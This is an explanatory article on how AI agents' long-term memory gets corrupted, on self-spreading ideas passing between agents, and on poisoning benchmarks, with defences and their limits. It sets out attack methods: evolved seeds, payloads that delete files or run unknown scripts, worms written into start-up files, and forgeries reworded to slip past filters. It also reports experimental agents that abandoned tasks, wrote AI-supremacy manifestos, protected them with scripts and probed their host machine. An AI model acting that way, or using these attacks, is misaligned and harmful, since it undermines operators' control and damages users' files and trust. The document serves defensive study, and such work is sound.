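# How an AI system can check its own memory for corrupted content, and why the check can fail

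## Where an AI system stores what it has learned and how that gets corrupted

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that can also use tools to search, edit files or place orders. It works over many steps with some independence, and it often keeps notes from one session to the next. Contamination is content in an agent's notes, or elsewhere in the system, that changes what the system treats as true or how it acts, in ways its operators did not intend and would reject. Methods for finding contamination come from antivirus software, error correction and cryptography, and in many designs the system has to do some of the checking itself.

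Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory, and the firm requires it to vet every new supplier before the first order. The agent opens its notes and finds a line saying that a certain supplier is already approved. The agent may have vetted the supplier in March and recorded the result, it may have summarised an email from the supplier's sales office and left out the sender's name, or somebody may have planted the line. The words could be the same in each case, and the agent has no other memory to consult, because a language model retains nothing between calls except what someone feeds back to it. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, observe that the store is simply "the agent's own notebook" and that the agent has no mechanism for checking whether an entry is genuine.

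Some companies already try to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. They usually used a "Summarize with AI" button whose link contained a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The count includes attempts whether or not they worked, and how often they worked varied by assistant and over time.

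### The four storage places

Content can sit in four places in an agent.

| Place | How long content lasts | Who can write to it | Can the model read it as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output | Until someone retrains or edits the model | The developer, anyone who fine-tunes the model and, indirectly, anyone whose text enters the training data | No |
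| Activations: the temporary internal values the model computes while processing an input | One computation, or a session if the system caches them | In ordinary use nobody directly, since they follow from weights and context; someone with access to the running model can alter them | No |
| Context: the text the model is reading at the moment, including its instructions and its own earlier replies | One session at most | The operator, the user, and the author of any page, email or tool result that the agent opens | Yes |
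| Long-term memory: files or a database outside the model | Across sessions, until something deletes it | The agent, anyone who can induce it to write, and anyone with access to the store | Yes, once the agent retrieves it |

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent memory slightly differently, as text, weights and "latent" internal states. This section divides text into context and long-term memory because a false line in the context disappears when the session ends.

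The supplier line is in an external store, the easiest of these places to inspect. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) find in *Learning to Remember* that external stores offer the strongest support for records of origin, permissions and deletion logs, and that memory inside the model offers the weakest. If training had put the same belief into the weights, an inspector would have no line to find, and removing the belief might take another round of training. Memory in non-textual form also saves the model from re-reading a long history, as *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) explains, but this removes the one stage at which a person could have read the content.

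Most writing to long-term memory goes through the agent. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels:

- Some text in front of the agent tells it outright to store something.
- The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions, contains a general policy such as saving whatever seems relevant, and the agent applies it to whatever it reads.
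- The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history into a summary that it keeps.
- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure.

An instruction determines what is stored only in the first channel. In the others, what is stored depends on the model's own judgement, so an outsider can corrupt the memory without access to its files if the agent reads the outsider's page.

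Content also moves between the places. When the purchasing agent opens its notes, the supplier line passes from long-term memory into the context. The model then encodes the context into activations, which in the usual architecture are vectors that it caches for use with later words; *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes this step, which leaves the weights as they were. Hu and colleagues write the whole loop in symbols. At each step the agent takes an action

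a = π(o, m, Q),

where o is what it observes, Q is the task, m is what it has retrieved from the memory store M, and π is the agent's policy, which the model and its weights supply. The results of the step, call them φ, pass through an operator F that selects what deserves keeping, and a further operator E merges entries, resolves conflicts and discards the rest, so that the new store is E(F(M, φ)). The supplier line therefore influences an order, and the order leaves an entry of its own. A month later the notes may contain the line and a record of four uneventful purchases, which looks like corroboration and is only the line's own effect.

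*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post from the security organisation OWASP, describes how Cisco researchers tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A user copied a code project, the agent offered to install missing packages, and the user agreed. Attacker-controlled content then entered the agent's persistent memory and, through it, the system prompt. There it could affect other projects and survive a reboot. Anthropic has since stopped user memories from entering the system prompt.

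### Memes, viruses and poisoned notes

The vocabulary for such cases comes partly from biology. Dawkins (1976), in *The Selfish Gene*, coined "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission or imitation, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a way of building arches. A meme has no fixed wording. Dawkins describes the meme of Darwin's theory as what everyone who understands the theory has in common, however they would phrase it. This makes an idea hard to find with a text search, since the supplier claim, for example, could appear in ten files and be worded differently in each. A mind virus is an idea or goal that makes an agent that adopts it pass it on to other agents. Experimenters have begun to test this possibility.

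In *Computer Viruses*, the journal version of a 1984 paper, Cohen (1987) defined a computer virus as a program that infects others, which means that it alters them so that each carries a copy of the virus. The copy may differ from the original. His sample virus attaches itself to the front of a program file, so anyone who runs the file also runs the virus. A worm spreads through a network without infecting other programs. Cohen's example is the Xerox worm, which once accidentally caused a denial of service.

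Cohen's virus also checks for a trigger, a condition, such as a date, that sets off the damage. Until the trigger occurs, an infected program behaves almost normally. A backdoor in a language model also depends on a trigger. It is a behaviour that someone has trained or built into the model, and it appears only when a particular word, phrase or situation is present. For example, a purchasing model with a backdoor might assess every bid fairly except those that contain one odd product code.

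Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it and follow it as though it came from someone entitled to give instructions. For example, a supplier's web page might contain a hidden sentence telling AI purchasing agents to rank that supplier first. Cohen had already noted that there is no fundamental distinction between information used as data and information used as program. Dash and colleagues find the same weakness in language models, which process all their input as one sequence and cannot reliably identify a passage's source.

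Memory poisoning means planting a false or harmful entry in an agent's long-term memory. The supplier line is an example if somebody planted it. The attacker only has to get the entry written once, whereas an injected instruction has to be in the context every time it is to work. In O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, the security analyst David Kasabji adds that the agent may act on the entry weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

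### Changed, true, harmful

Checking the supplier line could mean asking whether it has changed since the agent stored it, whether it is true, or whether acting on it will do harm. People treat these as one question, which causes a lot of confusion about "verified" memory.

An integrity check detects changes by comparing stored data with a trusted record made earlier. A match shows that nobody has altered the line since then, but a false claim that the agent took from the supplier's own brochure would also match. A cryptographic signature has the same limit. As Rahman and Kim point out, it proves that some authorised component wrote the entry but doesn't prove that the content is true. *MutMem-V2* (2026) describes a system that keeps signed evidence of changes to an agent's memory, and states explicitly that the system's classification of a suspect entry does not establish whether the entry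 is true. An accurate line can also fail the integrity check, for example after a clerk corrects the spelling of the supplier's name.

Whether the line is true depends on the purchasing office and its records, so it can become false without being edited, for instance when an approval expires. In a separate post on memory in its Microsoft 365 products, Microsoft recommends that a system re-evaluate an entry each time it retrieves one, because a memory that was safe to store can become stale or misleading.

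A memory entry can be true and still cause harm. An entry saying that the firm approved a supplier may be true, but if the approval was for office paper, the entry could mislead an agent that is about to order brake components. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help-desk agent that reads a fraudulent log entry claiming that a user, Bob, is an administrator. The agent grants Bob administrator rights and records in its memory that he has them. Because the record is accurate and no one has changed it since the agent wrote it, it would pass checks for both alteration and accuracy. A later session then trusts Bob because of that record.

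A false line may also do no damage if the agent never buys from that supplier. Alteration can be benign even when it spreads. For example, Cohen outlined a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses program files to save disk space and copies itself into each of them.

Each question needs its own evidence. Checking whether a memory has changed requires an earlier copy that the culprit could not reach. Checking whether it is true requires some access to the world outside the notes. Checking whether it is harmful requires some idea of what the agent will do next and what its operators would accept. An agent that has only its memory file may have none of these.

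### Accident and adversary

Much corruption happens without an attacker. A disk fault flips a bit, a summary drops the condition "for orders under 500 euros", or a rule stays in memory after the policy behind it has ended. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists incompatible, invalidated and contaminated information among the things that persistent memory accumulates. To the agent, these errors look much the same as deliberate tampering. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco says that companies assume an instruction is accurate because it has lasted, when it may be either a stale rule or the result of a successful manipulation.

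Accidental corruption does not adapt to the check, so a check that catches most random faults this year should catch about the same share next year, provided the faults keep coming from the same causes. An adversary who knows the check looks for whatever it lets through and sends only that, so a detection rate measured on past attacks may predict very little about future ones.

Rahman and Kim tested this on a filter that scores memory entries for suspicious wording. Like the supplier line, each forged entry implied that the agent had already completed some required safety step, and one of the test tasks was a purchase. The filter stopped every forgery in its original form. The researchers then gave a language model the filter's list of warning signs and asked it to reword the forgeries, and the reworded versions succeeded as often as forgeries did with no filter. The paper is a preprint in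 which they promote a rival defence, the agents ran on older models, and the attacker learned after each attempt whether the filter had caught it, which real attackers may not. But the filter failed for a reason that does not depend on those details. The successful forgeries were plain sentences of the kind an honest agent writes after doing its job, so a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject the honest notes.

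An attacker can sometimes evade a memory check without knowing how it works. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the memory's contents, and prompt-injection detectors still did worse on plausible false facts than on explicit commands. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, reports a similar weakness in detectors that look for attack signatures. It proposes recording each entry's source, which makes a bad write traceable but cannot stop a trusted agent from making one after being misled.

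### Judging a memory with the mind it shaped

The central difficulty with self-inspection is that a system's memory may influence how the system judges that memory. Suppose the purchasing agent audits its notes. In Hu and colleagues' notation, the audit is another action, π(o, m, Q), where the task Q is now to decide whether the line about the supplier is sound. The retrieved memory m is still an input, and the policy π still runs on the same weights. When the agent looks for support, it finds four uneventful purchases that it made because of that line. If the notes also contain a rule that supplier entries need no second look, the agent may skip this search entirely.

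Dash and colleagues describe how use can reinforce corruption in HERMES, one of the agents they examined. HERMES refines its stored procedures after use and counts every step that ran without an error as validated. If an attacker has inserted a step into a procedure, each error-free run validates that step again, and later revisions build around it.

Microsoft advises that deterministic software outside the model should control access to memory, because it does not consider instructions to a model a reliable security boundary. Such software can compare copies and enforce permissions, but someone still has to specify which entries are acceptable. General guarantees are scarce even for ordinary programs; Cohen proved, for example, that no procedure detects every virus.

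The difficulty also depends on what is corrupted. An agent with a single false line about a supplier in its memory can still phone the purchasing office, and will probably find the error if it does. A false rule about when to make such calls does more damage, because it keeps the agent from making the call that would reveal the error. Corrupted weights could affect how the agent understands what the office tells it.

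## Ideas that spread from one AI agent to another

A false line in one agent's notes misleads that agent until somebody removes it. If the line also includes an instruction to pass it on, cleaning one agent's notes may achieve little, because that agent can get the line again from the next agent it talks to.

Suppose two purchasing agents at different firms can exchange messages. The first tells the second that a certain supplier needs no vetting and that other agents should hear about this. The second agent accepts the idea and writes it to a file. When its session ends, it loses its context, and the file is its only record of the idea. In its next session, it reads the file, mistakes the note for its own earlier conclusion, and passes the idea to a third agent. Any of these steps could have failed. The second agent might have disbelieved the message, believed it but not written it down,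 or saved it in a file it never reopened.

An early demonstration was Morris II, an email worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented in 2024. It attacked AI email assistants that store incoming messages and pull relevant ones back into their context when drafting replies, so a malicious message could go out again in the assistant's own mail. Zhang, Wei and colleagues point out in *AgentWorm* (2026) that this kind of spread stops once the assistant no longer retrieves the message, and that the attacker never gains lasting control of the agent. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues observe in *Mind Viruses* (2026) that the storage system does the copying in such attacks, and nobody has to persuade the agent of anything. They study whether an idea can spread by persuasion.

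### A team of six and a chain of pairs

In the first of the two setups, six agents work on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. They take tasks from a queue, edit the same files and send each other private messages, and each has its own memory file. One of the six has a different system prompt, which gives it a belief and a drive to spread that belief. This agent can only send messages.

The researchers generated the infecting texts, or seeds, with a language model, Kimi K2.5. The model produced variants, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the model then altered the variants again, typically for nine generations. The payload is the part of a seed that states what the host is to believe or do. The four payloads were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI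 over humans. The researchers class the first two as benign and the other two as misaligned.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used the agents' memory files to decide which agents the idea had infected. At the end of a run, each agent learned that its context was about to disappear and got one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. When the idea concerned whales, an agent scored 1 if it merely retold a story it had heard, and 3 if it had taken up the cause, for instance by building a conservation tool. The researchers also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods noisier.

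This is a sensible test of what will survive into the next session, but it misses an agent that changes its behaviour without writing anything down, so a high infection score is more reliable than a low one. In the AI-welfare runs, DeepSeek V3.2 never wrote to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited capability rather than resistance. Reading the agents' messages instead would also miss some changes. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a simulation on networks of 18 to 42 agents, found that many shifts in belief leave no sign in what the agents write.

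With that exception, the benign ideas spread in every model tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one whale run, a team of Claude Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact marine biologists, but had no email to do so with. In the AI-supremacy runs, Gemini agents dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos and set up scripts to keep the manifestos in place. In one trial out of 20, an agent probed the cloud machine it was running on. Agents talked about converting or "purging" colleagues much more often, even when both agents in a conversation had started clean.

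The spread also depended on which agents could write to each other. When the first agent could write to only one other agent, which could then write to the rest, the idea usually got no further than that second agent. The researchers had evolved the seeds in a team where every agent could write to every other, which may explain some of this failure.

The second setup, called the virus chain, imitates a large network whose members meet briefly. Two agents, each with its own isolated computer, have ten turns to exchange messages. Then both lose their context. Each keeps a memory file, any other files it has made, and a file called SOUL.md that describes its character and aims. The design comes from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, which inserts SOUL.md into the system prompt every time the agent starts. The researchers infected the first agent through SOUL.md and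 had it meet a batch of clean agents. Those that became infected met the next batch, and so on. A target counted as infected if its files reflected the payload and were likely to make it spread the idea when it next started.

The researchers also tested payloads that call for an action. One was designed to make agents create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, another to quietly tamper with a programmer's saved work, a third to delete personal files, and a fourth to run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop (a hop is one transmission from agent to agent), then stayed roughly level. A fifth payload, designed to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

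Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist better, but the pattern is inconsistent. GPT-5.4 had ignored AI supremacy in the coding team, yet in the chain it was about as susceptible to the action payloads as the much smaller Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The seeds in this comparison had evolved against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which may make other models look more resistant than they are. The evidence for Sonnet's immunity is stronger, because the researchers also tried to evolve seeds against Sonnet itself, including some that called for a benign action, and failed. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the other two were in its fellowship programme. The team has published the transcripts, so others can check the comparison.

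### How many meetings an idea needs

The chain gives an estimate of p, the probability that an infected agent infects a clean one when they meet. If each infected agent meets m clean agents, it produces on average

R = p × m

new carriers. After g rounds a single carrier has led to about R^g carriers in the latest round. The number grows if R is greater than 1, in other words if m is greater than 1/p.

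The value of p depended heavily on where the carrier had stored the idea.

| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of attempts | Target infected | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up file (SOUL.md) | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Copies in the start-up file spread if each carrier has at least two meetings, since 1/0.55 is about 1.8. Copies in other files need six meetings per carrier, since 1/0.17 is about 5.9. If every carrier has four meetings, each start-up copy produces an average of 2.2 new carriers, which leads to about 52 new carriers in the fifth round. Each copy in another file produces an average of 0.68, so these copies have usually died out by the fifth round.

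Most of this gap comes from carriers that never passed the idea on. Without those meetings, carriers convinced about 71% of their targets when the idea was in the start-up file and about 55% when it was elsewhere. The program loads the start-up file for the model at every session, but the agent has to open any other file itself and decide that its contents matter. The Cisco attack on Claude Code used a route similar to the start-up file. Anyone with limited time to check an agent's files should therefore start with those that load automatically.

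The 1/p rule is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores chance. With p at 55% and exactly two meetings per carrier, R is 1.1, which is above the threshold, so the number of carriers grows on average. But a single carrier fails to pass the idea on at either meeting about 20% of the time, and the standard calculation for branching processes gives a 67% probability that the whole chain eventually dies out.

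The rule also assumes that all agents are alike and that none already has the idea. If half the agents in a network run on an immune model, the threshold for start-up copies doubles to about 3.6 meetings. In a small group, carriers soon meet agents that already have the idea. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that false content from well-connected agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while false content from agents at the edge often stayed there. An agent may also hear the same idea from several peers, which *Belief Cascades* identifies as one influence on how beliefs spread. The rule cannot represent this repetition because it uses a single p for every meeting.

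Finally, conditions in the chain favoured spread, because the agents had just started up, had little to do, and found another agent already connected to them. In variants of the experiment, agents with a blank start-up file were easier to infect and agents with coding tasks were harder. The tasks helped mostly by distraction, since infected agents worked on leftover project files instead of passing anything on. A colourful personality did not protect an agent, and one that spoke as a pirate accepted the payload in character.

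### Retelling and exact copies

An idea tends to change as many agents retell it. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the ideologies from the coding team to the chain, some spread for ten hops, but often only a small or distorted part of the content survived. They then evolved new seeds in the chain, and many of these also lost their content over longer runs. One began with the claim that AI agents owe their existence to American technology and civilisation. Several hops later, the agents told each other that they depended on a stable Linux system. An argument for AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real.

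Two processes caused the drift. Agents tended not to overwrite their existing start-up file, so the new idea merged with the default text about being helpful and resourceful. Each agent also retold the idea in its own words, usually in a form that the next agent was more likely to accept. In the runs that drifted, the infection rate did not fall, but the agents were passing on a different message. An inspector who searched the tenth agent for the original claim might therefore find nothing, even though the agents were still infecting each other.

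The evolutionary procedure reduced copying errors by adding an instruction to copy the text word for word. The researchers compare the result to a quine, a computer program whose output is its own source code. If every agent copies exactly, each receives what the first one sent, and errors accumulate only when an agent decides to edit. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole start-up file with the text. Claude Haiku was more reluctant, so the ideological seeds that worked on it had agents create additional files and pass those on. Exact copying also has a disadvantage for an attacker, because identical text in many places is the easiest kind for a search to find.

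Some agents edited the text anyway, and a few edits helped it spread. The researchers ran the four action payloads for 20 hops, wiping every file except the start-up file so that they could follow the changes. For the cryptocurrency advert and the installation script, some versions that survived to the end infected more agents than the original did. One successful edit named a particular agent as the source and told readers to trust the protocol. Another added a growing list of the agents that had supposedly carried the text. Any agent could have written any part of that list, so it doesn't prove where the text came from, even though it looks like a record of origin.

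### Warnings, and agents that cleaned their own files

The strongest defence that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested was one paragraph added to the start-up file. The paragraph tells the agent that self-spreading ideas are circulating among agents, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. The researchers used their first version without tuning it, and it stopped all four action payloads in the chain.

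They then tried to evolve seeds that would get around it. They tested more than 150 seeds over 15 generations, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, and none spread beyond one hop. The best seed they describe made that first hop about 5% of the time. A few targets agreed to carry out the action but refused to pass it on, which also ended the chain.

The warning works so well because it describes the instruction to spread, which these seeds needed. Any seed that toned down this instruction stopped spreading. But all the seeds came from a procedure that produces explicit instructions, and the researchers say that a subtler design, or one that persuades the agent to disregard its system prompt, might get through. The warning could also make agents too suspicious, since ordinary office messages ask people to do something and tell their colleagues. One warned agent apologised to its partner in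 case it had mistaken a genuine test for an attack.

Several agents did more than refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with the seed already in its start-up file, and therefore in its system prompt. It described the text as a self-propagating worm, deleted it and warned the other agent. In other runs, a clean agent that had the warning persuaded its infected partner to rewrite its own start-up file. One partner that removed the seed this way left itself a note saying that its files might be compromised and that it should not follow them blindly.

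These cases show that an agent can find and remove contamination in its own instructions, even while those instructions shape how it reads them. But the conditions were easy, because the text openly demanded replication and the model's weights, which supplied the standard for rejecting it, were untouched. Other agents approved the same kind of text. In one published exchange, an infected agent told its partner that its protocol contained pressure tactics, but sent the full text anyway for the sake of transparency. The partner counted this openness in the protocol's favour and copied the protocol.

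A warning about requests to spread an idea doesn't help when the idea spreads without a request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, in which words with no apparent connection to a concept make a model favour that concept. (Subliminal learning is a related effect that works through training.) They used subliminal prompting to bias one agent in a network of six, for example towards a particular animal, and measured the other agents' answers. In both network arrangements they tried, the bias reached every agent, growing weaker with distance but staying above the normal level. The conversations looked harmless, and the bias could spread without the sender or receiver noticing anything.

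A bias that weakens as it passes between agents falls short of a self-sustaining outbreak, which would require each agent to pass on as much as it received. *Thought Virus* first appeared with "viral misalignment" in its subtitle. The version listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses "spreading subliminal biases" instead, which describes the result better. Such a bias is nevertheless the harder case to detect by inspection, because it may not be stated in any file, and an agent that read its own notes would then find nothing to object to.

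### Social networks, simulated and real

To test whether an idea could spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation called Clawstagram and let six agents fill it with posts. A new agent then browsed the site, where a post carrying the idea was at the top. If the agent wrote the idea into its files, it lost its context, returned two simulated hours later and could write a post for the next new agent to read.

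No seed infected a second agent, even when the payload was harmless or the agents had a blank start-up file. Some posts infected the first reader, but agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. When an infected agent wrote a post, it mixed the payload with the philosophical talk that filled the site, and the diluted version didn't convince any other agent. The site was small, and returning agents often recognised the same few names, which may have discouraged them from posting. The researchers still think their version of the site was easier to infect than the real one.

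They succeeded only when they had ordinary software do part of the copying. They altered the installation script in one of the payloads so that it overwrote the agent's start-up file directly. A post then completed one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, and it failed on Claude Haiku. They did not test longer chains.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts made up to March 2026. After removing a spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that looked like attempts to start a mind virus. In nearly every cluster, a handful of accounts produced most of the traffic. One post asked agents to write in a particular forum and to attach the same invitation to everything they posted afterwards. Some agents complied, but when seven accounts that posted in sync stopped posting, activity in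 the forum soon stopped too. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though people as well as agents had taken an interest in it. The search relied on keywords and shared text, so it would have missed anything as subtle as the bias in Weckbecker's network.

Zhang and colleagues had much more success against OpenClaw itself, running the unmodified program on an isolated network. Their worm starts with a single message that gets the victim agent to write the worm into a core configuration file. The worm then runs at each restart and sends itself to agents that the victim meets. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 82% when the infected agent recommended an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. The worm spread for up to five hops, weakening mainly because models reworded the text as they passed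 it along.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. An add-on in a marketplace stays the same however many agents recommend it, as does a script that overwrites a file, so the attack no longer depends on agents repeating a message accurately. A defence can therefore work without persuading the model to reject the attack. OpenClaw's sandbox, which limits what an agent can touch on its computer, stopped the worm completely. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the deployments they observed had switched on the controls that break the infection cycle.

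### Spiral Personas

In the best-known account of AI-generated ideas spreading outside the laboratory, people carry the ideas. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a personality in a chatbot. The personalities had much in common, above all a quasi-religious interest in spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas. Nearly all the cases date from 2025, with a surge in early April, and the vast majority began with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

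Typically, the user first posts a manifesto on the persona's behalf. The user then posts less about their earlier interests, and the model writes more and more of the posts. Many of these pairs of user and persona then spread two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are fuller descriptions that let a particular persona reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and they produced such a persona about half the time.

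The cycle is the same as in the virus chain, except that a person takes the place of the files. The model retains nothing when a chat ends, but the user saves the text, pastes it into the next session and shows it to others. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April 2025, and users say this contributed to the surge, though Lopez notes that the surge had started before then.

Lopez considers three readings of the personas, more than one of which could be true. They might be something like friends, with fairly human wishes for company and continuity. They might be parasites, or they might be a hostile AI's first clumsy efforts. Lopez thinks parasitism is the most likely, in the biological sense, which requires no intention. A persona that spreads by feeding a user's false beliefs could harm its host without planning to, as a tapeworm does. Lopez thinks most cases fit this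 description, although psychosis was the exception and some users seemed to come to no harm.

One reader objected that the comparison leaves out the most important cause, the users' beliefs. People who think they have met a conscious being in distress will try to help it, and posting strange texts on its behalf is then misguided altruism. Explaining Christianity as the spread of an infectious text, while ignoring what Christians believe, would make the same mistake. Another reader argued that selection alone would fill the forums with claims of consciousness, because the chatbot versions that make them will spread better whether or not they are conscious. The first reader replied that selection works here through people's choices, so nobody can predict which text will spread without knowing what moves people to share it. That seems right, and it makes the two explanations compatible. Lopez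 answered that people's willingness to spread the texts does not settle the matter, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy to spread it.

Selection explains why some texts last, but not why so many users came upon the same themes independently. Lopez infers this independence from users' complaints that others had stolen their insights, and suggests that the convergence is a sign of what the AI systems want, if the personas are sufficiently agent-like. A shared tendency in the models would also produce it, because most of these users were talking to the same model.

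Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some evidence for the shared tendency. Their evolved seeds were full of similar language about consciousness, resonance and networks of "nodes". To test whether selection had produced this language, they had Kimi K2.5 write new seeds without selection, from a prompt stripped of hints. The node imagery appeared in 85% of these, compared with 79% of the evolved seeds. Most other models they tried showed the same themes, but Llama 3.3 clearly did not. Removing the themes from existing seeds made the misaligned ideologies spread less well on average, so the language may help somewhat, but the models produce it before any selection.

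Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025 and thinks the likely reason is that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August, although the company restored the model within days after users campaigned for it. This timing also suggests that the pattern did not persist mainly through copied texts, because it should then have depended less on one model. Copying still played some part, since the seeds worked on the later version of ChatGPT. This evidence comes from public posts that one person collected and read by hand, with no comparison group. It cannot show how common the personas were or rule out that some of them had an aim.

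Another stated purpose of many of the manifestos Lopez found is to get their ideas into the training data of future models. If that worked, a later model might produce the persona without any seed, and its memory would contain no text for a check to find.

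## False entries in an agent's long-term memory

A planted note about a supplier causes harm only if the agent stores it in memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts differently because of it. Studies of memory poisoning measure these steps separately, and many of their headline figures look contradictory only because they describe different steps.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for comparing memory systems, write the cycle as two equations. An agent works through a series of sessions with one task each. After session t, the memory system updates its store:

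M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here M_{t−1} is the memory before the session, and τ_t is the record of the session: the request, the agent's actions, what its tools returned, and the final reply. U stands for whatever the system does to turn that record into entries. Some systems extract short facts, while others save the whole session as a note and link it to older notes. Before each session, the system fetches what seems relevant:

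c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request, ρ is the search method, and c_t is the text that the system gives the agent along with the request.

Suppose that in session 1 the purchasing agent opens a supplier's web page to find a phone number, and the page also states that the firm has already approved this supplier. The page is part of τ_1, so U may condense it into the entry "approved supplier". In session 2 the user asks for office chairs, and ρ does not retrieve the entry. In session 6 the user asks for brake parts. The entry resembles this request, so ρ includes it in c_6, and the agent skips vetting the supplier.

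The probability that the entry does harm is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If all three are 90%, the attack succeeds about 73% of the time. If any one is 10%, it succeeds at most 10% of the time.

### What the experiments measured

In MINJA, a Memory Injection Attack from 2025, the attacker only sends queries, and the agent stores the harmful records itself. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) give its success rate under idealised conditions as over 95% for getting records into memory and 70% for the whole attack. They then ran attacks on agents that handle electronic health records, using three fairly small models. The attacks were much less effective when the memory already held legitimate records.

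Competition at the read step would explain this, since ρ returns only a few entries and legitimate ones take some of the places. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two memory systems in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases. As they increased the number of background records from 50 to 500, the share of answers that matched the attacker's target fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39% and 44%. A different search method roughly halved that share on one of the systems, to about 21%. A full memory therefore gives some protection but is not a reliable defence, particularly because an attacker can word an entry to resemble the requests it is meant to answer.

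In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls one document that the user shows to an assistant, and uses it to try to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. A language model developed a reusable template for the attack, which the researchers tested on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. When the assistant decided for itself what to store, it stored false preferences and beliefs between 64% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% of the time (GPT-5.5). False memories meant to cause actions, such as using a particular tool, succeeded only 6.5% of the time on Sonnet and between 67% and 97% of the time on the other five models.

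The researchers tested the later steps separately. The system retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when a new request was on a related topic, and at most 18% of the time when it was not. Once an agent had retrieved a relevant false memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases. The ICML 2026 listing of *Hidden in Memory* describes these last figures as a share of successful injections, but the full paper counts only injected memories that the system had also retrieved. The full attack, including every step, succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related agent tasks, depending on the model.

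Sonnet's three rates multiply to between 3% and 4%, close to the bottom of that range. Its resistance comes almost entirely from the write step, because it still acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved. A Sonnet agent that inherits its notes from a model that stores false memories more often would lose most of this protection. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. This shows that the attacks carry over to real products, but it doesn't give a success rate for new attacks, since all 25 had already worked.

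The agent's design matters as well as the model. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and HERMES on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and tested them with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks covering the four write channels they had identified.

| What the attacker does | Channel | Written by OpenClaw | Written by HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to store something | Instruction | 18% | 43% |
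| Makes the instruction take effect when the user gives a routine reply | Instruction | 68% | 76% |
| Repeats a claim so that it survives summarising | Summary | 45% | 85% |
| States a plausible fact that fits the saving policy | Saving policy | 8% | 65% |
| Supplies a fake record of a past success | Saving policy | 32% | 73% |
| Adds a step to a task that becomes a procedure | Procedure | Not applicable | 58% |

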